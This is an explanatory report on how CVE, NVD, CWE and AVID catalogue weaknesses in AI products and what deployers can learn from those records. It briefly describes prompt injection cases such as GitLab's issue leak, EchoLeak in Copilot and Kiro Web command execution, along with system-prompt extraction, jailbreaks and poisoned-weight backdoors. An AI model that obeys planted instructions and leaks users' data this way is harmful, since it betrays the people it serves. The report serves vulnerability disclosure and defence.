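# Public vulnerability databases for AI models and how deployers use them

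## Vulnerability records and the people who use them

A vulnerability database is a public catalogue of known weaknesses in products, mostly software, that an attacker could use. The best known belongs to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each publicly disclosed weakness an identifier, such as CVE-2024-3303, and a short structured record. The shared identifier lets a product's maker, a customer's security team and a scanning tool's vendor know they are referring to the same weakness. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains the list with US government funding, which was saved only at the last minute in 2025 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

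AI products now appear in these records. Some of their weaknesses are ordinary programming errors. Others come from what a model learned in training, and a system designed around software versions handles those less well. Both kinds matter to a deployer, an organisation that uses a model or AI product in a particular setting. A firm that lets a model read its customers' email, for example, is exposed to flaws in both the model and the code around it.

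AI has also lengthened the list because people use it to find bugs in other software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of new records in 2025 at 48,150, based on figures from the tracker CVE.ICU. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for that year. O'Flaherty, writing the same month, still gave a forecast of 96,000 for the whole of 2026. The list is too long to read in full. Organisations use software to match the records against an inventory of what they run, so the exact contents of each field matter.

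### Weakness, exploit and harm

Safety engineers and security professionals describe much the same problems in different words. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines four of these terms as part of designing a common form for reporting problems with AI systems. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second.

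In its broad sense, "vulnerability" is too wide a term for sorting records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define it more narrowly as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such an impact means that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or the service stops. By this definition, a medical chatbot that gives an honest patient the wrong dose has a flaw but not a vulnerability. If a stranger can plant text that makes the chatbot send the patient's file elsewhere, it also has a vulnerability, and once a file has been sent, there has been an incident. CVE records cover only vulnerabilities, while databases built for AI, such as the nonprofit AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), have a broader scope.

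A CVE record documents a weakness in a product. An exploit is a working method of using that weakness. Years may pass before anyone finds one, and researchers often build exploits that no criminal ever uses. Evidence of exploits or harm, if any exists, tends to come later or from other sources, so readers can easily mistake a CVE identifier for a sign that someone was harmed.

### From report to update

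For ordinary software, the process begins with a finder, who may be an outside researcher, a customer or an employee of the company that makes the product. The finder reports the weakness to that company, often through a bug bounty, which pays for such reports. Both sides then usually keep the weakness secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the company prepares a fix. The CVE Program describes embargoes as a common element of disclosure policies but imposes no policy of its own.

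The identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the programme authorises to assign identifiers within a stated scope. SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025) reports more than 460 CNAs. Many are suppliers that cover their own products, and others are research firms, national response teams or bug bounty companies. The CNA with the best-fitting scope gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, so a supplier is often the first to decide whether its own product has a vulnerability. If the weakness is already public and the CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation known as a Root must decide instead. If the weakness is not yet public, a finder who disagrees can only use a dispute procedure.

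Once a CNA has made an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must contain at least one product, the type of vulnerability, a description in English and a public reference. It does not have to contain a fix, since CNAs should assign identifiers even when no fix exists.

Other organisations then add data. For years the main one was the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. NVD staff aimed to add severity scores and machine-readable product lists to every record, but NIST gave up the attempt after submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 it has added data only to records that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely gives its own score where the CNA has supplied one. The remaining records stay in the database as "lowest priority",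 and users can request more data by email. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also adds fields through its Vulnrichment project, and has announced that it wants to expand this route for outside contributions.

Finally, the user installs the fixed version. If the product runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier installs it instead.

### The record for CVE-2024-3303

GitLab is a platform where software teams store code and track work in "issues", tickets that a team can keep private. In February 2025 the company disclosed that an attacker could extract the contents of a private issue from its Enterprise Edition by prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. The CVE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) is the official record of the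 vulnerability.

| Field | Entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Reserved 4 April 2024, published 13 February 2025 | GitLab |
| Affected versions | From 16.0 to before 17.6.5; from 17.7 to before 17.7.4; from 17.8 to before 17.8.2 | GitLab |
| Weakness type | CWE-1427 | GitLab |
| Severity | 6.4 out of 10, "medium" | GitLab |
| Solution | Upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or above | GitLab |
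| References | A GitLab issue and a bug bounty report, both restricted | GitLab |
| Credit | The finder, "joaxcar", through the HackerOne bug bounty | GitLab |
| Exploitation | None | CISA |
| Automatable | No | CISA |
| Technical impact | Total | CISA |

The two dates in the first row are more than ten months apart. A CNA normally reserves an identifier after it receives a report, so GitLab probably knew of the weakness for most of a year while its customers ran the affected versions. The year in an identifier is therefore a poor guide to when a weakness became public.

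The record's version ranges seem exact, but it is inconsistent about which editions are affected. GitLab's description limits the problem to the Enterprise Edition, while the record's product code, which scanning software can match, covers every edition. A scanner that relied only on the code would raise a false alarm at a site running the Community Edition, which people who read the description could avoid. The maintainers of Debian, a Linux distribution, marked their GitLab package as not affected on their tracker page, *CVE-2024-3303*, because the weakness is specific to the Enterprise Edition.

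NVD staff eventually narrowed the product code. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-3303 Detail* (2025) was last modified on 6 August 2025, almost six months after publication. cert.dk's mirror of the data from that date, *fkie_cve-2024-3303* (2025), lists codes for the Enterprise Edition only. It also lists a second severity score, 5.7, because NVD's analysts rated the attack as less complex than GitLab had and saw no threat to data integrity. Under the policy NIST adopted in April 2026, a second score like this would normally appear only on request.

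The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness rather than individual cases. CIRCL, a Luxembourg response centre, reproduces the definition of CWE-1427 on its page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A product with this weakness builds prompts from outside data in a way that the language model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. NVD's analysts entered "insufficient information" instead of this label.

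CISA filled in its three fields on the afternoon of 13 February 2025, about six hours after GitLab published. The exploitation field's value of "none" therefore reflects what the agency knew at that time, and the entry still has that timestamp.

The record lacks technical detail that a deployer might want, because both references were closed to the public at first. In its patch notice of 12 February, GitLab (2025) promised to open the issue behind each security fix 30 days after release. The record also doesn't name the model or AI feature involved, so a customer who had switched off some of GitLab's AI features could not tell from it whether the problem still affected them. In the notice, GitLab did tell customers who ran GitLab on their own machines to upgrade immediately, and said that GitLab.com was already running the patched version.

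### Three kinds of weakness in AI products

"Upgrade to 17.8.2" is a clear instruction. How much safety it buys depends on where the weakness sits.

The vulnerability in a record may be a bug in the software that loads or serves a model. The library that opens a model file, or the server that passes the model's answers to users, can have the same coding errors as any other program. GitLab's February notice covered nine vulnerabilities, most of them plain coding errors. One is a useful example, though it was unrelated to AI: certain long-lived connections could go on accepting access tokens after somebody had revoked them. A programmer can add the missing check and test that a revoked token no longer works. Customers who install the new version no longer have the problem.

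An attacker may also have tampered with the model or its data, even if the surrounding software has no flaws. For example, they might alter a model file before the deployer downloads it, or plant training data that makes the model misbehave on a particular cue. The CVE Program's rules allow a CNA to treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. If only the downloaded file was altered, the deployer can discard it and get a clean copy from a source it can check, much like an ordinary update. But if the attacker tampered with the training data, there may be no clean copy until the developer retrains the model, and other models built on the bad one may have the same defect.

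Vulnerabilities that come from learned behaviour are the hardest to fix. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any documents as text, and it learned from examples which parts to follow. This makes it susceptible to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which are user inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct. Further training or filters around the model may make attacks succeed less often, but no test can establish that a new wording of an attack will fail.

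In November 2025, GitLab (2025) fixed CVE-2025-6945, another prompt injection weakness. Hidden prompts in comments on a proposed code change could leak information from confidential issues. The weakness affected versions starting with 17.9, the release line directly after 17.8. A customer who upgraded promptly in February and then stayed current would have moved straight from one prompt injection weakness to another that put much the same information at risk.

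Other suppliers' records have similar gaps. On 4 November 2025, Salesforce published two prompt injection records for its programming tool Anypoint Code Builder, with fixes in versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.1 respectively. In the second record, as CIRCL reproduces it, the field meant for automatic matching still has the earlier version number, so a scanner using that field would wrongly treat version 1.11.6 as safe. The security company Tenable assigned CVE-2025-36730 to a weakness in the coding tool Windsurf that allowed a file's name to carry instructions to the model. That record is more specific than GitLab's about the setting, including the model (SWE-1) and the mode of use, but it lists no fixed version.

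Updates for this third kind are still worth installing. The GitLab weakness required a model that hidden text could mislead, access for that model to private issues, and a way for the contents of those issues to get out. Ordinary software controls the last two, so a supplier can close them permanently. The record doesn't show whether GitLab did that or only made the model harder to fool. This matters to deployers because a software fix should still work after a change of model or attack wording, while extra resistance in the model may not.

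Deployers of a hosted model may have no update to install, because the developer can improve or worsen the model on its own servers without changing the customer's software. CVE records have a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, although people still disagree about which weaknesses in models should get a CVE identifier. A deployer who reads a record with this tag can wait for the developer to fix the problem, or can limit what the model can access and do in the meantime.

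### What each party wants from a record

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and the people who file reports asked above all for simple forms and few barriers. Recognition also matters to them. CVE records have an optional field for crediting finders, which is where joaxcar's name appears in GitLab's.

Developers, the organisations that make the models and AI products, have to reproduce a problem before they can act on it, and they need more than the model's name to do so. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, which can determine what law applies. Most reporting systems ask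 only for the model, or leave the other details to free text.

A coordinator passes reports between the parties and helps them agree on when to publish. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, CISA and MITRE all do this. AI gives coordinators more to do because one attack can work on several developers' models, and developers do not by default pass reports on to each other. Without a coordinator, the finder has to notify every developer. Few of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to had heard of these bodies, though awareness was higher among software security experts. Security professionals wanted compatibility with CVE and CWE, so that reports about models can go through the channels they already use.

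Deployers are the last to use a vulnerability record, and they usually had no part in writing it. They need to know whether they run the affected product, whether the weakness matters in the way they use it, whether anyone is exploiting it, and what to do until a fix arrives. Deployers who read the description in GitLab's record can answer the first question. The record is of very little help with the second, which depends on the task, users, inputs, data, tools and permissions around the model. In February 2025, for example, a company that used private GitLab issues to track unpatched security holes in its own products had reason to upgrade immediately, while a company with nothing sensitive in its private issues could have waited.

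## Which AI weaknesses get a CVE identifier

GitLab's customers had a record to read, but many known weaknesses in AI products have none, often because the organisation entitled to decide first judged that the problem did not qualify. The CVE Program leaves these decisions to its CNAs' judgment, within rules whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

### The programme's test, applied to AI

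The programme's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is the narrow test described earlier, which requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is much broader and covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This second part is close to what Longpre and colleagues call a flaw, but limited to security. People who disagree about an AI case can therefore both cite the definition in their favour.

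A CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, expects the vulnerability to become public, and has the product in its scope. It must not refuse only because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people have a name for the problem.

Ordinary bugs in the software around a model pass this test easily. If a library runs code hidden in a model file when it opens the file, an attacker gains access they should not have, and the library gets an identifier. Products that contain the same faulty code share that identifier, and updating the library in a product doesn't create a new one. A deployer who searches only for its AI product's name can therefore miss a record that applies to the product.

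The rule mentioned earlier on maliciously modified products allows CNAs to assign CVE identifiers to tampered models but does not require them to, so two CNAs could reach opposite decisions about the same poisoned model without either breaking a rule. The rule does not cover general-purpose code that was malicious from the start. By that logic, a well-known model with altered weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) could qualify, but a model that criminals built for their own use could not.

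The rules are hard to apply to learned behaviour. A problem with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes most invented facts and offensive answers. The ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" defence should not count either, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. This wording seems meant for products such as malware detectors, but it also fits a model's trained refusals, since developers know that some attempts will get through. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text would therefore probably not count.

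Prompt injection has a stronger case for a CVE identifier when the model can reach private data or use tools. If planted text makes an assistant send out a confidential file, confidentiality is lost, and the product's design made this possible by giving the model both the text and the file. According to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the CVE programme's AI Working Group leaned early on towards separating injections that only evade detection, which generally would not qualify, from those with familiar security effects such as the exposure of personal data.

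The CVE rules also cover how many identifiers to assign when a product is vulnerable because of the way it uses another product's functionality. Each faulty implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise one identifier must cover them all. Taken literally, this means that if no application can safely combine untrusted text, private data and a model that acts on instructions, a single CVE should cover prompt injection across the whole industry. In practice, GitLab, Salesforce and Windsurf have separate records. That makes sense if each supplier could have built its product more safely, or if the CNAs weren't sure, since the rules favour separate identifiers in that case too.

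### The AI Working Group's attempt at guidance

According to Zafran, the programme set up the working group in August 2024 to say which problems in AI systems should qualify for a CVE identifier. By December it had 30 members and had written a survey on the question. That month, a member of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might set the scope of CVEs in AI instead (CVE Board, 2024).

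The survey covered members' views and the specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 22 January, which give no figures. The group was also still working out its vocabulary, including the differences between a model, a system, an architecture and a set of parameters. These distinctions affect assignment because a CVE record has to name a product, and people who disagree on whether the product is the model or the application around it are unlikely to agree on whether the product has a vulnerability.

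By the middle of 2025 the group had collected a sample of existing AI-related records and was writing a playbook for triage and assignment, with a first draft due by 7 July (CVE Board, 2025). The Board received the draft by 1 October (CVE Board, 2025). It was written for organisations that release AI-enabled products and covered problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post. They also discussed the need for more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

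In 2026 much of the programme's public work on AI concerned the large number of bugs that AI finds in other software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on this subject on 30 July, and more than 700 people registered. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies assign identifiers to bugs they find in other suppliers' products. Neither the forum nor the pilot addresses when a model's own behaviour should get an identifier. The August 2026 rules have no separate test for AI, so each CNA still applies the general one.

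### What developers choose to record

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in its products and services. Its assignment policy, published on 20 November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements), policy bypasses and other problems of behaviour or content, which it calls model safety vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asks people to report those through other channels.

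The policy also limits which conventional security problems get identifiers. OpenAI will generally assign them for vulnerabilities in software that it distributes, such as an application that customers install, but generally not for problems on its own servers. The weakness must be exploitable and important, and misconfigurations don't qualify. The policy covers only weaknesses discovered by people outside the company's normal internal security processes, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to creating records for those its own teams find. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name, but an injection that made an installed coding tool run an attacker's commands could plausibly qualify. A serious flaw in the hosted ChatGPT service, however, might never get a CVE record.

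This is hard to reconcile fully with the programme's rules, under which CNAs should disclose and assign an identifier to any vulnerability that could cause significant harm or that requires action or risk assessment by someone other than the supplier. OpenAI can reasonably say that customers do not need to act on a flaw it has already fixed. But a customer whose data was exposed for three months before the fix still needs to assess the risk.

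In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from customers. Google had a similar plan by that December, as the CVE Board noted. The best-known AI example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files, leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers and published a record in June 2025, although customers had nothing to install. Under OpenAI's general practice, a similar flaw would probably get no identifier.

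A record of this sort can still be useful after the fix. On 25 November 2026 Amazon published CVE-2026-136267 for Kiro Web, a hosted development environment with AI agents for programmers. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, crafted content could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's environment when the agent repeated that content back to the user. Amazon has addressed the issue, and customers don't need to do anything. The record also gives the affected period, 18 May to 30 October 2026, and lists five examples of models with which the problem could occur, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A customer can use those details to work out who ran the service with one of these models in those months, and whether that environment held passwords worth replacing.

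Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. The word "services" is not enough to tell how Anthropic will treat flaws on its own servers, since OpenAI's scope also includes services.

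Anthropic's older policies on incoming reports separate security from model behaviour, though they don't govern CVE assignment. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 offers rewards for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. The policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes adversarial testing of its models.

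Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic accepts reports of ways around that permission prompt. If a user switches on the mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. The CVE rules treat well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to a product's default settings similarly. A deployer that turns on such a mode should not expect a CVE record for the resulting risk.

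### Should a model have its own identifier?

The fullest argument against is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. A model, on this view, is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. The exploitable conditions are in that software, and so are the places where somebody can apply a patch. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and much of the software that runs on them, proposes two questions for any suggested CVE:

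1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function (turning inputs into outputs) in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or would the record only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. If an attacker copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, the service should have limited access. If a model reveals pieces of its training data, the remedy is again in the surrounding system, such as monitoring queries. If malicious code runs when a model file loads, the flaw is in the file format or the loading framework. NVIDIA compares these cases with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. The vulnerability is in the application that passed on the text, since the database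 works as designed.

The one exception is deliberate poisoning of training data. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger this way leaves a reproducible defect in a specific set of weights, and a CVE can identify that defect. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better than a CVE.

The argument is persuasive for jailbreaks. Under the CVE rules, a CNA assigns a single identifier when it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed separately. A thousand jailbreaks of one model might therefore end up in a single record with no fixed version, and every current model would have a similar record. Scanning software would permanently show the same alert for all of them, so deployers could not use the alerts to choose between models.

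Other parts of the argument are weaker. The SQL comparison doesn't extend to the remedy, because programmers can reliably separate data from commands in a database query but not in a language model's input, where both arrive as text. In any case, a CVE doesn't require a fix. The argument also depends heavily on what "intended function" means. If a model's function is only to turn inputs into outputs, then no output can be a failure. By the same reasoning, a program with a missing permission check hasn't failed either, since it does exactly what its code specifies. But a successful prompt injection is a failure of the model if its function includes following the developer's instructions over those in a stranger's email.

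The Kiro Web record is evidence on the second question. Amazon assigned the identifier to the application, as NVIDIA would want, but the problem occurred in combination with specific models. Models can therefore differ in their susceptibility to an attack, and customers would have learned less from a record that omitted them.

One argument for cataloguing model weaknesses is that they can last a long time. A report from the research organisation RAND, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), examines generative AI systems component by component, from the training data to the user interface. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. Many can be only partly patched. They arise from the data, the architecture or the goals of training, and can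 persist from one version of a model to the next, so the remedies are mostly safeguards around the model, checks on the origin of data, and continuous monitoring. The report recommends establishing criteria for cataloguing such weaknesses and bringing them into existing vulnerability management.

A catalogue limited to weaknesses that suppliers can patch would leave out the ones deployers have to live with longest. That is a good reason to record them somewhere, but a weaker reason to give them CVE identifiers, because RAND's 31 items are classes of weakness and CVE records describe single cases. All 31 could become entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) without any individual model receiving a CVE.

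The two positions come closest on poisoned training data. NVIDIA treats it as an edge case, while Alhajjar and colleagues found that training data presents the greatest overall risk of the components they examined. Both can be right because NVIDIA is judging how few model problems suit a CVE, while Alhajjar and colleagues are judging how much harm a problem could do. Poisoning also suits the CVE system unusually well because many products may build on the same compromised weights, and their users need a shared name for the problem to find out whether they are affected.

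Neither position deals well with a weakness specific to one model version, such as a new release's lower resistance to prompt injection than the previous release. Such a weakness would arguably satisfy NVIDIA's second question, and a deployer could respond by staying on the older release. OpenAI's policy would probably exclude it as model behaviour.

### CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection

CWE already has an entry for prompt injection, the best-known of these weaknesses. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, based partly on suggestions others made in 2023. It is a subtype of command injection (CWE-77), an older family of weaknesses in which a program treats outside data as a command. The entry, which CIRCL reproduces with its history, lists several stages at which the weakness can enter a product, including the application's design, its integration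 with a model, and the model's training. The entry therefore does not settle whether the model or the application is at fault.

Under the guidance for CWE-1427, analysts should use this weakness type when the fault is in how a product builds its prompts. A different type may be appropriate for jailbreaks, or for cases where a product drew on third-party sources it should not have trusted. Read strictly, this guidance could exclude instructions hidden in a web page or an email, which many people would consider the central case of prompt injection.

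CNAs don't apply the label consistently. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 records that carried it. One of them, CVE-2026-124158, describes an unsafe call to a software library in IBM's operating system IBM i that let a logged-in user gain administrator privileges. This has nothing to do with language models, so the label is probably a mistake. Another record covers REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. Users could get its chat assistant to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. VulnCheck assigned that identifier, but a developer with a policy like OpenAI's might well have classed the weakness as model behaviour and not assigned one.

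A search for CWE-1427 also misses weaknesses in AI products that are recorded under older CWE entries. Cisco notes that the CWE catalogue now includes AI-related examples under SQL injection, path traversal and code injection.

### How many CVEs concern AI

Published counts of AI-related CVEs range from a handful to several thousand. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, gives the largest count, 6,086 CVEs that affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025. They filtered a database of 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check the results. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classed about 1.57 per cent as relevant to AI. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted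 only CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations, and found four in 2024.

| Source | AI-related CVEs | Period | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 6,086 | 2018–2025 | Anything that affects AI systems, including graphics chips and their drivers |
| Maugeri | About 2,000 | 2021–2025 | Conventional bugs in the AI supply chain, plus attacks on AI itself |
| Fluency Security | 4, then 13 | 2024, then part of 2025 | AI frameworks and their implementations, without most secondary tools |
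| CIRCL | 32 | Up to early December 2026 | Records labelled CWE-1427 |

Hardware probably explains much of the gap between the two largest figures. Of the 6,086 CVEs, 3,127 fall under graphics processors and other AI hardware, mostly memory errors in low-level code, which leaves 2,959. The figures also cover different periods, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. For 2021 to 2025 alone, the yearly figures from Girnus and colleagues work out at 3.3 per cent of all CVEs, about twice Maugeri's share. Whether a flaw in a graphics chip's driver counts as an "AI vulnerability" depends on the definition. Companies need to know about such flaws if they run models on their own machines, but mostly not if they rent a hosted model.

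Maugeri comes closer to measuring weaknesses in AI itself. About 1.05 per cent of the records involved traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and 0.52 per cent, roughly 670 records in about five years, involved attacks aimed at AI itself. Even this figure depends on how an AI system interpreted descriptions that are often short.

Growth in CVE counts doesn't necessarily mean that products have become more dangerous, because the counts also depend on how hard people look for bugs. The TrendAI count jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. The rise to 2,130 in 2025 is better evidence of a real trend because it was spread over more kinds of product, though it too reflects search effort. CVEs that people find with AI are a separate matter, since the affected software need not contain any AI. Epoch AI reports that the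 number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search result is most informative for software that a deployer installs itself and whose supplier regularly publishes records. Outside researchers can examine such software, and the supplier's customers need a record to patch it. Even then, an empty result is modest evidence. In 2024 the programme's administrators contacted 124 CNAs that had been inactive for a year, the CVE Board heard that December. Some had misunderstood their responsibilities, and others said they had no vulnerabilities to disclose. Coverage may also vary by country. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Western databases underrepresent Chinese AI platforms, because Tencent, a Chinese company,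 accounted for eight of the 35 AI-related submissions to their bug bounty programme.

A weakness can also be public, and even under attack, before it has an identifier. In November 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed urgent cases in which several CNAs each pointed to another as responsible. Researchers had begun an experimental scheme that lets one CNA claim such a case, and had used it more than ten times. Disagreement over whether a problem is a vulnerability can also cause delay. In January the CVE Board (2026) reviewed a dispute, not specific to AI, in which a supplier did not at first accept that a reported problem was a vulnerability, and another CNA eventually published the record. Participants clarified that the 72-hour period for assigning an identifier starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a dispute over that question can last much longer.

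An empty search result for a hosted service has some value if the supplier publishes CVE records for flaws that it fixes itself, as Microsoft does, but very little if the supplier generally doesn't. A specialist body is unlikely to publish the missing records soon. TechInformed reports that the Cloud Security Alliance's AI arm became a CNA in 2026, but that its initial scope covers only its own software tools.

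The absence of a CVE is no evidence that a model's learned behaviour is safe. Developers exclude most problems with learned behaviour from CVE assignment, and other public sources are incomplete. CERT/CC has published notes on some jailbreaks, and AVID has paused new vulnerability entries. A company that plans to let a hosted assistant read email from strangers should assume that the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, whatever a CVE search returns. Before signing, the company should also ask the supplier how customers would learn of a flaw that had exposed their data if the supplier had already fixed it.

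## How databases of AI failures structure their records

Deployers who find no CVE record for a model's behaviour can search several databases built for AI. Depending on the database, an entry may be a test result, a method of attack, an accident, or a jailbreak that works on eight companies' products. The number of entries in each database is therefore not comparable, and the word "report" also means different things in different databases.

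### Reports and vulnerabilities in AVID

AVID, a project of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, keeps two kinds of record: reports, which each document one occurrence of a failure with evidence for it, and vulnerabilities, which each describe a recurring failure mode illustrated by one or more reports. AVID uses the term "vulnerability" much more broadly than the CVE rules do. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* extends the term to unintentional failures, such as demographic bias in a dataset, so its meaning is close to what Longpre and colleagues call a flaw.

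AVID's documentation uses the vulnerability entry AVID-2022-V001 as its example. The entry covers gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to AVID, the reports AVID-2022-R0001 and R0002 measure this bias in two contexts, with different metrics and datasets. In the public list, however, R0002 tests another model, xlm-roberta-base. R0003, which covers stereotypes about professions in bert-base-uncased, fits the description better. Volunteers do much of the work on AVID, and mistakes like this are a reason to open a linked report before relying on it.

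Every AVID report has one of four types, ordered from least to most quantitative evidence, according to the documentation page *Base Classes*. The counts below are from AVID's public list, *Database*, as of March 2026.

| Type | Evidence required | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative look at one sample or a few | 15 |
| Advisory | A qualitative evaluation that draws on several incidents | 125 |
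| Measurement | A quantitative evaluation, with its data and metric | 595 |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | 5 |

The order reflects the kind of evidence, not how serious the problem is. One Issue concerns an exposed database that leaked sensitive information, while a Measurement can show that a model resisted nearly every attack. Some reports also fit their types badly. All the reports that repeat a CVE are Advisories, although a CVE need not involve a single incident. The five Detections all date from 2022, so no later test result has a formal finding that its figure is critical.

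### The fields of a report

AVID's "problem type" field has three parts: the report's type, a description, and a class that shows what sort of record it is. The class can be a CVE entry, an ATLAS case study, an incident from the AI Incident Database, an evaluation of a language model, or undefined.

Another field records what the problem affects. It lists the developer, the deployer and the "artifacts" separately, and each artifact is a dataset, a model or a whole system. CVE records have no place for a deployer. Separating the deployer from the developer is useful when a bank's chatbot fails because of the bank's own instructions to the model, since the same model may work well elsewhere.

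Reports with test results also have a metrics field, which holds the result and any method the tester used to decide whether it was serious enough to matter. References can be articles, code, screenshots or free text. The impact field holds the classification, and the last main field credits the finder.

None of these main fields is for a version number, a fixed version or the status of a repair. This causes little trouble with downloadable models, whose names often identify the release, as in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, but more with hosted products. For example, the title of a report on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, doesn't show which model Rufus was using at the time. According to the documentation, a record may describe mitigation techniques, but software can't search for a remedy as it can for a fixed version in a CVE record.

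*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reproduces a typical short report, AVID-2025-R0002. It describes a model that rates text as positive or negative, and whose rating of a neutral sentence about where a film was shot depended on the country named. A tweet described the problem in March 2022, and the model's documentation now lists it as a known bias. The report consists of a few lines of description, a link to the model's page and a classification. The bias involves no attacker, so it would never qualify for a CVE identifier. But it would matter to a company that sorts customer reviews from many countries, and much less to one whose reviews never mention a country.

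AVID's own taxonomy classifies that report by effect and by stage of development. Its effect falls under bias and group fairness in the ethics domain (the other domains are security and performance). Its stage is deployment, the last of six stages that begin with understanding the business problem. This scheme is now one of several in AVID's *Taxonomy Library*. AVID publishes its taxonomies in the format of MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, so an organisation can add its own scheme and map AVID's records to it. A security team can then use CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, while a policy team sorts the same reports by regulatory category.

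This only helps if somebody does the mapping. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every entry in the AI Incident Database, which also supports several taxonomies, has its basic fields filled in, but the optional classifications are inconsistent and underused. A search by category there would miss many relevant entries. AVID could easily develop the same problem as its taxonomies multiply.

### The 2026 rebuild

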